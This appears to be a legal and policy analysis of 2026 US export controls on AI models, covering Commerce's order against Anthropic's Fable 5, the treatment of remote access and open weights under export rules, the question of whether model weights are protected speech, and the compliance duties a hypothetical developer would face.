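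Both of Lutnick's powers require an export, reexport or transfer of an item. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguished three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export law applies most easily to weights, because a developer that sends them abroad has clearly exported something. But Anthropic kept the weights of both models on its servers, so a control on weights would have affected foreign employees who handled them, not customers. It might also have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

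Lutnick's letter also named the models rather than their weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Technology has to be information about some other item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, when nobody had AI models like Fable 5 in mind.

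An answer from a model might count as technology if it contains information necessary to make or use controlled hacking software. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so this theory avoids any argument about whether Anthropic released something. It could support an order to block certain kinds of answer. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick did not mention answers, and that an answer nobody has yet requested is at most something a user could obtain.

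BIS's rules on hacking tools also weaken this theory, because they require no licence for most defensive work. If a German security company asked Fable 5 to explain a weakness in its own code, the answer would rarely need a licence under those rules. An order based on the model's answers should have treated that company differently from a Chinese government agency, but Lutnick's order treated them alike.

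Of the three theories, only access would cover everyone in the letter, but it conflicts with advice that BIS had given for 17 years.

### The cloud opinions

In January 2009 BIS (2009) advised an unnamed company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit any item to the customer. Also sending the customer controlled software or an unpublished manual would be an export. If the customer sent results abroad, the provider was not the exporter. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, but a separate rule still barred it from knowingly helping with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons projects.

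Two years later BIS addressed the provider's own staff, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) explained that a cloud provider does not make deemed exports merely by employing foreign IT staff. The firm cautioned that the opinions covered few situations and left the customer responsible for compliance. DeButts (2014) concluded that a provider need not police its servers but remains responsible for what it actually knows.

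The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the situation closest to a hosted AI model. A company asked about an online store whose customers used programs on its servers instead of downloading them. BIS reasoned that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back receives no software. No software was therefore exported and no licence was required, even when a foreign government used encryption programs that it could not have downloaded without a licence. A chatbot customer does much the same thing, sending text and getting text back. The opinion therefore undermines the access theory, but BIS left room for the theory about answers by adding that "there may be export of technology in this context".

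The cloud opinions do not bind Commerce forever. BIS warned that different facts might lead to different duties, and the company in the 2009 opinion could not see what its customers were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model and monitors its use. BIS can also change its interpretation, but courts usually expect an agency to explain a change. Lasnik set aside the State Department's approval of gun files in 2019 partly because the department had not explained its change. Lutnick's letter came with no new interpretation of the cloud opinions, and all three were still on BIS's website at the end of June. Even the 2025 control on model weights had left foreign customers free to use closed models over the internet.

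### Release, object code and distillation

For foreign users inside the United States, Commerce needed to show a release. BIS explained in its 2016 rule that potential access is not a release because it does not "reveal" the technology. For example, an engineer who has a key to a filing cabinet but never opens it has learned nothing from the drawings inside. A Fable 5 user lacks even potential access to the weights, because no prompt lets the user inspect them. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that calling a user's exchange with the model a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

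The essay supports that conclusion by comparing access to a model with access to object code. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that does not make object code a controlled release, then being able to copy a model through its answers should not make access to the model one either. The person with the object code also has the complete program, which a chatbot user never gets.

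This comparison is useful but limited. BIS expressly exempted object code from the deemed export rule, so the exemption is not evidence of what "release" means elsewhere. The exemption also applies only inside the United States, so a company that sends object code to Lisbon has exported it.

Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on someone else's model's answers to a very large number of questions. The copy lacks the original's weights but can acquire some of its abilities. Anthropic could hardly dismiss the danger, because it had itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of copying its models this way. Keeping the weights on an American server protects less than it seems to if a rival can obtain much of a model's value through a chat window.

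But distillation takes far more answers than an ordinary customer collects. If a rival needed ten million answers, a user asking 50 questions a day would take almost 550 years to collect them. The rival would have to use automated queries or thousands of accounts, and a developer can look for both. The distillation argument therefore supports limits on bulk use, and perhaps checks on large customers, much better than it supports a licence for each foreign user. Lutnick's order followed a report about a jailbreak, and new classifiers against hacking requests helped to end it, so in practice the order was not aimed at distillation.

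The table compares BIS's published guidance with the June order for some simple cases.

| Transaction | Under BIS's earlier guidance | Under the letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sends a copy of the weights to an office in Lisbon | Export | Licence needed |
| A customer in Lisbon sends prompts to Fable 5 on an American server | No export of software | Licence needed |
| The same customer receives an answer containing controlled know-how | Possibly an export of technology | Licence needed |
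| A Brazilian visitor in California types questions into Fable 5 | Probably no release of the model | Licence needed |
| An American in Ohio does the same | No export | No licence needed |

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that the House of Representatives passed five months before the letter, would resolve most of this uncertainty in Commerce's favour. It would amend ECRA so that Commerce could regulate "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

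Under that definition, a customer in Lisbon and a Brazilian visitor in California would both have remote access to Fable 5 if they used it on a server in Oregon. Commerce would no longer have to argue that either had received the model, but it would still have to treat the model as an item under ECRA and make the finding about risk.

The bill would let Commerce write rules and would extend ECRA's penalties to people who provide access unlawfully, but it would not restrict any model by itself. Commerce would have to tell the responsible committees about planned rules, the risk they address and their economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval. Because this duty concerns regulations, it might not apply to a letter to a single company.

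The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on The Lobby, a website that tracks legislation. The bill's last recorded action is its referral to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version in December 2025. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse, as the ENFORCE Act did.

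The press release *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) states that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access". Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked the power it claimed in June. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about an existing power, and a House vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. BIS's opinions are stronger evidence because they show how the agency understood its rules before it had a reason to read them differently.

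### Questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked about the process under section 1758, the evidence for a military-intelligence risk, and whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models or also present in open-weight models that remained in use. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a request to fix the problem before they sent the letter, what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and who would decide. They requested a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day of Lutnick's second letter.

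Kessler answered some of these points at the July hearing. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a newspaper report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, makes such assessments. He thus answered the charge that officials had simply taken Amazon's word, but nobody outside government can judge the quality of the assessment without seeing it.

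Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies rather than pay for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

In objecting to the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power in an essay days before the letter arrived, and had asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Rozenshtein also thought Congress would have to write standards if the government wanted to switch models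 on and off.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* notes that the model had been public for little more than three days. That makes the claim of dependence look exaggerated, though a small company can quickly rebuild a product around a new model.

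Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The Harvard Law Review essay describes the protection for such materials as a limit on sanctions law that is absent from the EAR. But section 1758, on which Lutnick had relied, incorporates the same limit. If a court accepted that a model's answers resemble publications, the argument would therefore count against the order's reliance on section 1758, but not against its other legal basis, § 744.22(b).

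The suit faced obstacles unrelated to AI. Legion's American staff lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic chose to disable the model for everyone, although the order did not cover them. Legion could answer that the order left Anthropic no practical alternative, and that it directly covered Legion's employees in Canada. The government could also have argued that judges may not review such decisions, as the Ninth Circuit held in 2021 about the transfer of gun exports. Even where such a bar applies, courts sometimes hear claims that an agency acted wholly outside its statute.

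No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so there was nothing left to vacate. A judge can continue with a case if the government stopped a practice merely to avoid a ruling and might resume it. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had reserved the right to adjust the controls. But Patel dismissed Bernstein's challenge to the amended encryption rules in similar circumstances, relying on the government's assurances.

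### What the order left behind

The withdrawn order binds no court and imposes no duty on any other developer, but Commerce did not give up the theory behind it. Lutnick announced that a licence was "no longer required" for exports and deemed exports of the two models, which implies that one had been required before. The old cloud opinions suggest that none was needed. A company can follow those opinions until it receives its own letter, but it may then have only hours to comply with the letter.

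Mayer Brown set out a broad and a narrow reading of the episode. On the broad reading, Commerce can require licences for remote use of any AI product, and perhaps of other cloud software with offensive uses. On the narrow reading, it was responding to the hacking abilities of two particular models. The narrow reading fits the facts better, since Commerce did not restrict Anthropic's other models. But when Kessler was asked how the government could make other laboratories join its voluntary review of models before release, he said they now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

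The order was powerful mainly because it took effect quickly. A court would probably have needed more than 18 days to decide whether access is an export, and during that time Anthropic could not sell Fable 5 to anyone. Anthropic agreed to new safeguards and closer cooperation, neither of which export regulations require. In 1996, the National Research Council described encryption companies similarly changing their products to get export approval. Those companies usually bargained before a sale, while Anthropic bargained after withdrawing a model it had already deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The shutdown also gave Anthropic's customers a reason to consider open-weight models, which the government cannot switch off by sending a letter to the developer.

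When BIS next dealt with remote access, in November 2026, it applied licensing to the chips in the data centre, which fits its older position because chips do cross borders. Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, doubts that a system for controlling things can govern capabilities that people reach over the internet. The chip rule is an indirect attempt to govern those capabilities, but it would not have helped with Fable 5. That model ran for foreign customers on an American company's servers, and the government was worried about its abilities, not its hardware.

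## Open weights, the published exclusion and free speech, 2026

The Commerce Department could cut foreign users off from Fable 5 because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers. If the company had posted the weights on a public website on launch day, anyone could have run the model without Anthropic, and the letter of 12 June would have come too late to stop them. The file would probably also have fallen outside the EAR under § 734.7, the rule on published material, although that rule mentions datasets and algorithms but not model weights.

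### When weights count as published

Under the rule as it appears in the eCFR, weights count as published if they are unclassified and available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Price does not matter, because the rule's examples include subscriptions that anyone can buy.

Some developers put a condition on downloads, for example a form that requires a name and acceptance of a licence. If everyone who completes the form gets access, the weights are still available to the public, like books in a library that gives a card to anyone who asks. If staff review applications and reject some, the developer is choosing who receives the weights, and it is hard to call them public.

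The licence also matters, because the rule depends on whether people who download the weights can pass them on. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) noted that 4E091 would exclude many open models "depending on the terms of their license". A licence that bans redistribution clearly fails the test, but one that only bans certain uses, such as weapons work, probably passes, because it limits what people do with the weights rather than who may have them. The hardest licences to judge are those that allow sharing only with people who accept the same conditions, or that exclude the developer's largest competitors.

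| What the developer does | Are the weights published? |
|---|---|
| Posts them under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them | Yes |
| Sells them to anyone who pays, and lets buyers pass them on | Yes |
| Admits everyone who fills in a form, and allows redistribution | Probably |
| Allows redistribution but forbids some uses | Probably |
| Posts them but forbids redistribution | No |
| Approves or refuses each applicant | Probably not |
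| Lets anyone send prompts but keeps the weights | No |

Publishing a model's weights removes only the posted file from the EAR's scope. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) notes that the developer of an open-weight model need not publish its training data, full code or training process. Anything an American developer withholds remains subject to the EAR, as does a private version that another American company later trains from the open weights.

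### Whether posting is itself an export

When someone in Lisbon downloads weights from a server in Oregon, a file leaves the United States, which is normally an export. But the weights are already published by then, so the EAR no longer apply to them. The legal position is less clear if the developer uploads the file to a server in Frankfurt and opens the page to the public an hour later. For that hour, an unpublished copy is abroad, and the developer would have needed a licence to send it if a control like 4E091 had applied.

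The rest of the rule suggests that posting weights needs no permission. BIS names posting on the internet as a way to publish, which would mean little if every posting needed a licence. Officials wrote special provisions to control the posting of encryption software in 1996 and gun files in 2020, but they have written none for weights. A developer might still need government approval to post a model classified as a munition, because the ITAR's test for public material is stricter.

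An is-informed letter would test this reading. Suppose BIS learns that an American developer will post a powerful model on Friday, and writes to the developer on Thursday that any export of the weights needs a licence. The weights are unpublished, so BIS has jurisdiction over them. The developer could argue that posting the weights cannot violate the EAR because it takes them outside the regulations. BIS could reply that offering the weights to the whole world is the export it prohibited. No court appears to have decided the point. A developer threatened with criminal penalties would probably wait, so the letter might stop publication even if BIS's reading were wrong.

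### Copies sent before posting

Publishing weights does not excuse earlier exports. If a developer sends controlled weights to a tester in Warsaw on Monday and publishes them online on Friday, it still needs a licence for Monday's transfer. From Friday, the tester can pass on its copy without a licence.

Paragraph (a)(5) of the rule makes an exception for material that its author intends to publish. If the author sends a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or "some other representation of knowledge" to journal reviewers, co-authors, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, the EAR treat it as already published. Weights that accompany a research paper might qualify. A copy sent before launch to a cloud company that will host the model probably would not, because the company is not considering it for publication.

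The rule does not limit who can do the publishing. If a thief posts a developer's private weights, anyone can download them, so they arguably count as published. The government could still prosecute the theft and any unlicensed export that came before the posting, but it would have a much weaker case against people who downloaded the weights later.

### One recipient or everyone

An American developer usually needs a licence to email its weights to a company on the Entity List, but it needs none to post the same weights on a site where that company can download them.

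Critics regard the published exclusion as a defect because export control is supposed to deny capabilities to particular adversaries, and an open release gives those adversaries everything a private sale would. A company that expects to be refused an export license could also lawfully avoid the restriction by publishing the model's weights, although few would, since giving a model away destroys most of its value as a product. The exclusion mainly benefits people who wanted to publish anyway.

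Defenders answer that a foreign army that buys a model privately gains something its rivals lack, whereas a public release also reaches American companies, researchers and officials, who can study the model and prepare defences. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also be a prior restraint if weights are speech. For weights, at least, the exclusion was deliberate, since BIS kept published models out of 4E091 after weighing their benefits against their risks.

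The defenders' argument is strongest for an article or a dataset, which is useful mainly because it informs readers. It is weaker for weights, because most people download them to run the model, and a hostile user can run it too. BIS also made that judgement before it knew of any open model above its threshold.

### Whether weights are speech

The courts in Bernstein and Junger considered source code, which programmers write and read. They reasoned that it deserves protection because people use it to communicate, and that its ability to run a machine does not remove that protection. Only the second argument applies easily to model weights.

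*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people express ideas to each other in source code, while weights "function primarily as machine-readable instructions". The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which a musician can read. No expert can read weights that way, and nobody chose the individual numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the legal risks of licensing AI, similarly argues that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

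The case for First Amendment protection starts from the claim that posting weights shares knowledge among experts. Researchers measure how parts of a network respond to particular words, adjust those parts, and publish modified versions that others improve in turn. They cannot do most of this through a chat window. They need software to extract knowledge from the weights, much as astronomers need software to study a large file of telescope readings. The Abundance Institute argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) to the NTIA that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

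An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are "models of expressive activity" and have a clear claim to be pure speech, which receives the strictest protection. It concedes that this is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems. An obvious difficulty is that something made from speech is not always speech, just as a machine built by studying thousands of sermons might still be only a machine.

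Opponents of that view often focus on model outputs. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, which is hard to describe as a message from one person to another because its user and everyone at OpenAI might disagree. The article still accepts that weights may have some First Amendment dimension. The legal scholar Salib takes a middle position on outputs, comparing AI to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, which the government can regulate more easily than speech itself but not without limit.

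BIS's 2025 decision to classify weights as technology would also complicate the government's case. That classification treats weights as information, and § 734.7 counts even a computer-readable dataset as a representation of knowledge. A developer could cite both against a claim that weights are merely functional, although the classification does not bind a court on a constitutional question.

The Third Circuit's 2026 test for gun files is more practical than asking whether weights are speech in general. Under the test, a court considers who is communicating what to whom, and for what purpose. A university that posts a small model alongside a paper on how the model stores facts has a good claim to protection, while a company that posts a finished product for other businesses to install has a weaker one, even if the files have the same format.

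### What each level of scrutiny would allow

If weights are not speech, a licence requirement for posting them needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. The government would almost certainly meet that standard, so a developer would have to rely on other objections, such as the limits in ECRA.

If weights are speech but the government is regulating what they do, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny. Under the version in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce it. Its case would depend heavily on which foreign models are already available. If an American developer wanted to post a model slightly worse than a free Chinese one, a ban would prevent little harm, and the government should lose. The government would have a strong case if the American model could attack power stations in ways that no open model can.

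Strict scrutiny would apply if the government objected to the ideas a model conveys. Preventing mass-casualty weapons is a compelling interest, but the rule would also have to be narrow. A ban on posting any model trained with 10²⁶ operations would probably fail because it would cover many harmless models, but a ban limited to models that had passed a demanding test of weapons-making ability might survive.

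Function and ideas are harder to separate in models than in gun files. A model that breaks into a computer network causes harm through its actions, while one that teaches a novice to grow a dangerous virus causes harm through the information it gives, as a forbidden textbook would. The government's functional argument is therefore weakest for biological weapons, which are among the dangers officials fear most.

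A licensing scheme might fail even if its aim were constitutional. If weights are speech, requiring permission to publish them is a prior restraint, and courts would ask whether the scheme sets deadlines for decisions and allows judicial review. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

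### Building speech safeguards into a licence

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide.

The *Freedman* safeguards from film censorship show what this could involve. Officials would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to test a model and decide. To stop its release, the government would have to go to court promptly and prove that the model was dangerous. A published standard would define the dangerous abilities, so officials could not refuse a model because they disliked its developer or its political answers. With the June order against Anthropic, Lutnick gave no deadline for a decision, published no standard, and left it to others to sue.

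Such a scheme would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. Even if they are not, deadlines and a requirement to give reasons would protect developers from delay and favouritism. But the scheme would slow decisions and make secrecy harder. Judges would need to see evidence about weapons or hacking that the government wants to keep classified, and Clinton's 1996 order kept the question of foreign encryption products out of court for a similar reason.

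A more serious problem with the deadline is that a model released because officials ran out of time cannot be recalled, whereas a film licensed by mistake just lets the public see a bad film. The Fifth Circuit relied on the same concern about irreversible release when it kept Defense Distributed's gun files offline during the lawsuit. A scheme for weights could let a judge extend the deadline if the government showed a specific danger, which would preserve most of the safeguard without forcing a release.

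### An exception modelled on gun files

BIS could also narrow the published exclusion. Section 734.7(c) keeps certain gun files under the EAR after someone posts them, and BIS could add a similar paragraph for dangerous weights. Articles about how a model works, its architecture and its test results could stay outside the EAR, as printed gun plans do.

The gun clause refers to numbered entries on the control list, so BIS would need a new entry for weights to replace 4E091. It would also have to define which weights are dangerous. Tests of what a model can do would identify them better than 4E091's compute threshold, but results vary with the testers' skill, and users may find new abilities months after release. If BIS then followed its guidance on gun files posted before 2021, a developer might need a licence for a model that had already been online for a year.

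BIS interprets the gun clause to cover design files that software can convert with minimal effort. A comparable rule for weights would cover safe models that someone could easily fine-tune to be dangerous. Read broadly, such a rule might cover most capable open models.

The exception would also affect foreign models, because the EAR cover items located in the United States, whoever made them. If an American website such as Hugging Face hosted a dangerous Chinese model, the copy on its servers would become subject to the EAR. The site might then need a licence to let people in China download the model, even though they could still get it from a Chinese site. The control would therefore restrict American developers and websites most, and would be useful mainly when an American developer was about to release something that nobody else had.

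### Khawam's chokepoints

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, where users still depend on something others can withhold.

Computing power is the clearest candidate for control, since a downloaded model can't run without chips, and BIS's November rule already restricts the chips behind rented computers. But a model with a trillion two-byte weights just fits on 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together have a few per cent of the computing power at which the November rule begins to apply. A chip control can therefore slow a company that wants to train a new model or serve millions of users, but it does much less against a small group that wants to run one copy.

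A developer's unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR, and so is controlled technical help to a foreign laboratory. Restricting access to closed models is another possible control, because rivals can train open models on their answers. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic reported in October that it had faced industrial-scale distillation attempts. It responded by preventing users from altering conversation history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and by separating older models from newer ones. A company can take such measures without an export rule.

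Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that, by the government's own account, the misconduct behind its recent trade and sanctions measures involved fraudulent access to closed models and smuggled chips, not the publication of weights. If that is right, officials should pursue the fraud and smuggling directly. An essay in Just Security questions more broadly whether the assumptions about chokepoints that have guided American technology policy for most of a decade still hold.

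### Chinese models and the response to June

American controls on publication would matter less if developers elsewhere kept releasing strong models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to models from many companies. By 2026 they had a majority, with about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. These figures probably overstate China's share of the whole market, because people who choose OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, while many users of American closed models buy access directly from the developer.

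Graylin and Rosenwasser say the leading Chinese models are at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They add that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. These projects would continue even if every American developer stopped publishing.

The June order gave competitors a selling point. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and promised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro released a model built on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open weights so that they could "control their fate".

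Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three releases as responses to the order. That can only be partly true, because large models take a long time to train. The order more likely affected the releases' timing and marketing. Their argument that the order damaged foreign customers' trust is more persuasive, because an open model on a customer's own computers keeps working whatever the US government decides, though they do not show how many customers left.

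Foreign supply makes American controls less effective, but they can still be useful. If the best open model is six months behind the best closed American one, an order preventing the American model's release can give people those six months to build defences. Such an order achieves very little if foreign developers have already matched the model. BIS recognised this in 4E091, which exempted closed models that open ones had overtaken.

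### The July letter

In July 2026, the success of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, prompted reports that the administration might restrict Chinese or open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the Linux Foundation, published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

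The letter admits that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its main security argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. It adds that closed models can also be stolen or misused, and that their failures may go unnoticed outside the company. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and tests. They also defend distillation as a normal technique but accept action against unlawful ways of extracting value from closed models.

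The original signatories had commercial reasons to support open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones. That explanation became less complete as the list grew to include OpenAI and Google, which do sell such access. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign. Masnick (2026), a critic of the company, wrote that Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open weights but wanted to forbid everything that made them good.

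The best argument for restricting some releases is that anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with classifiers, but someone who had the weights could run the model without them and train away any refusals built into the model itself. Defenders' need for good models does not fully answer this argument, because a developer can give them access to a closed model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A single open release could permanently give thousands of attackers the same ability.

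Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, also made an economic argument, quoted in Truth on the Market, that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the most advanced models. This is plausible, since a free competitor reduces what a developer can charge. But it is an argument about industrial policy and would not help the government much in a free-speech case.

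The best argument against restricting publication is that a broad restriction would certainly do harm, while its benefits are doubtful. Small companies and researchers would lose the benefits that the NTIA described in 2024. Many would turn to Chinese models, which an American licence requirement would not remove from the internet. Companies would also depend more on a few closed providers, whose service the government had just shown it could interrupt. This argument is strong against a ban based on size or openness alone, but weaker against a narrow rule for a model that is far ahead of every open rival and has demonstrated a dangerous ability.

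### What Washington has proposed since

Restricting the publication of American weights would mean changing the export rules. Most proposals since July would instead restrict the use of Chinese models inside the United States, which would require other legal powers.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI (2026)*, a summary of reporting by Axios, says that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. A listing restricts what others can supply to a laboratory. It would not by itself forbid Americans to download the laboratory's published weights, although the article says it would effectively block American access to the technology. It would probably frighten some customers away. By July 2026 officials were considering procurement limits and security warnings instead of an outright ban. Zhou found that by mid-October they had still not listed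 any developer over distillation.

In August, the White House planned to exempt open models from its voluntary pre-release checks, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua reported that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would be tested, though officials might review an open model later if its abilities jumped. This order is strange for safety, because testing an open model after release cannot prevent its spread. The exemption makes more sense if officials believed that open American models were still well behind closed ones. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell exactly which models it covered.

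In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. A reprint, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. It was unclear whether the idea would become a formal rule. As of early December 2026, officials do not appear to have proposed requiring a licence to publish American weights, and § 734.7 still has no exception for them.

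## What each classification would require of one developer

This section compares the duties that a hypothetical California company would have under each classification. The company has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It employs 120 foreign engineers who are not permanent residents, sells access to customers in Germany and Singapore, and keeps a copy of the weights in Frankfurt. It plans to publish the weights in a year.

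In December 2026 these weights are EAR99, so the munition and 4E091 columns in the table are hypothetical. The weights become a publication only when the company posts them, so its plan to publish does not loosen any rule before then.

| | Munition | Dual-use, under a control like 4E091 | Dual-use, unlisted (December 2026) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Every year, with the State Department | None | None | None |
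| Indian engineer in California handles the weights | Licence | No licence for permanent staff | No licence | No licence |
| Encrypted backup in Frankfurt | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Running the model in Frankfurt | Licence | No licence if the site meets the security conditions | No licence | No licence |
| Customers in Germany and Singapore send prompts | Approval, probably for each customer | No licence | No licence | No licence |
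| Company in Singapore gets its own copy of the weights | Licence | Licence, which officials would presume to refuse | No licence | No licence |
| Posting the weights online | Government approval first | No licence | No licence | Already done |
| Thief takes the weights to China | Company must tell the State Department | No general duty to report | No general duty to report | Nothing left to steal |

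### If the model were a munition

The company would first have to register with the State Department. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration of Manufacturers and Exporters*, making a single defense article triggers this duty, even if the maker exports nothing. Businesses that produce only unclassified technical data are exempt, and a company whose only product is weights might qualify. But the exemption would be of little use, because the department normally gives licences only to registered companies, and this one would need them immediately.

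A new registrant pays $3,000 a year. On renewal, a company that received more than five approvals in the previous year pays $4,000 plus $1,100 for each approval above five. If the company needed a separate approval for each of its 120 foreign engineers, its next renewal fee would be $4,000 + (115 × $1,100) = $130,500. That would be a small expense for a company that can afford to train such a model.

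The duties that come with registration are more intrusive. The company would have five days to report a change of directors, senior officers or owners, or a new foreign subsidiary. It would have to give 60 days' notice before selling ownership or control to a foreign investor. It would also have to keep records of its defense articles and exports for five years after each licence expired. The record system would have to log every alteration and who made it, and officials could inspect the records at any time.

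Staff access would be the most urgent problem. Americans at the company could share the weights with each other, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* does not count transfers of technical data to US persons inside the country as exports. The 120 foreign engineers would have to stop handling the weights until their approvals arrived. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. Many of them are now citizens or permanent residents and would need no approval, but even a third of that share would be hard to replace.

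The backup in Frankfurt would cause less trouble. Under a State Department rule published in the Federal Register (2019), storing unclassified technical data abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption protects it. The encryption must meet a federal standard or be at least as strong as 128-bit AES, the US government's standard cipher, according to the text on FindLaw. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the owner also may not deliberately store the data in Russia or a country under an ITAR embargo, but Germany is not under one.

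This works for a backup but not for a copy that serves European customers, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. Decrypting them in Frankfurt would put a usable copy of a munition abroad, and the company would need a licence.

Selling access would probably be a defense service, since the company would be helping foreigners use a defense article. The company would need approval for its customers in Germany and Singapore, because the ITAR's exemptions for close allies cover Canada, Britain and Australia but not those two countries.

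The company would also need the government's approval before publishing the weights, and it might wait years for an answer, as Defense Distributed did.

If a thief took the weights to China, the thief would be the exporter. But the ITAR require anyone who knows that a defense article has gone to an embargoed country such as China to inform the State Department immediately. The company should then expect questions about how it had protected the weights.

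### If the model were a dual-use item

As long as its weights are unlisted, the company only has to rule out embargoed countries and prohibited users and uses.

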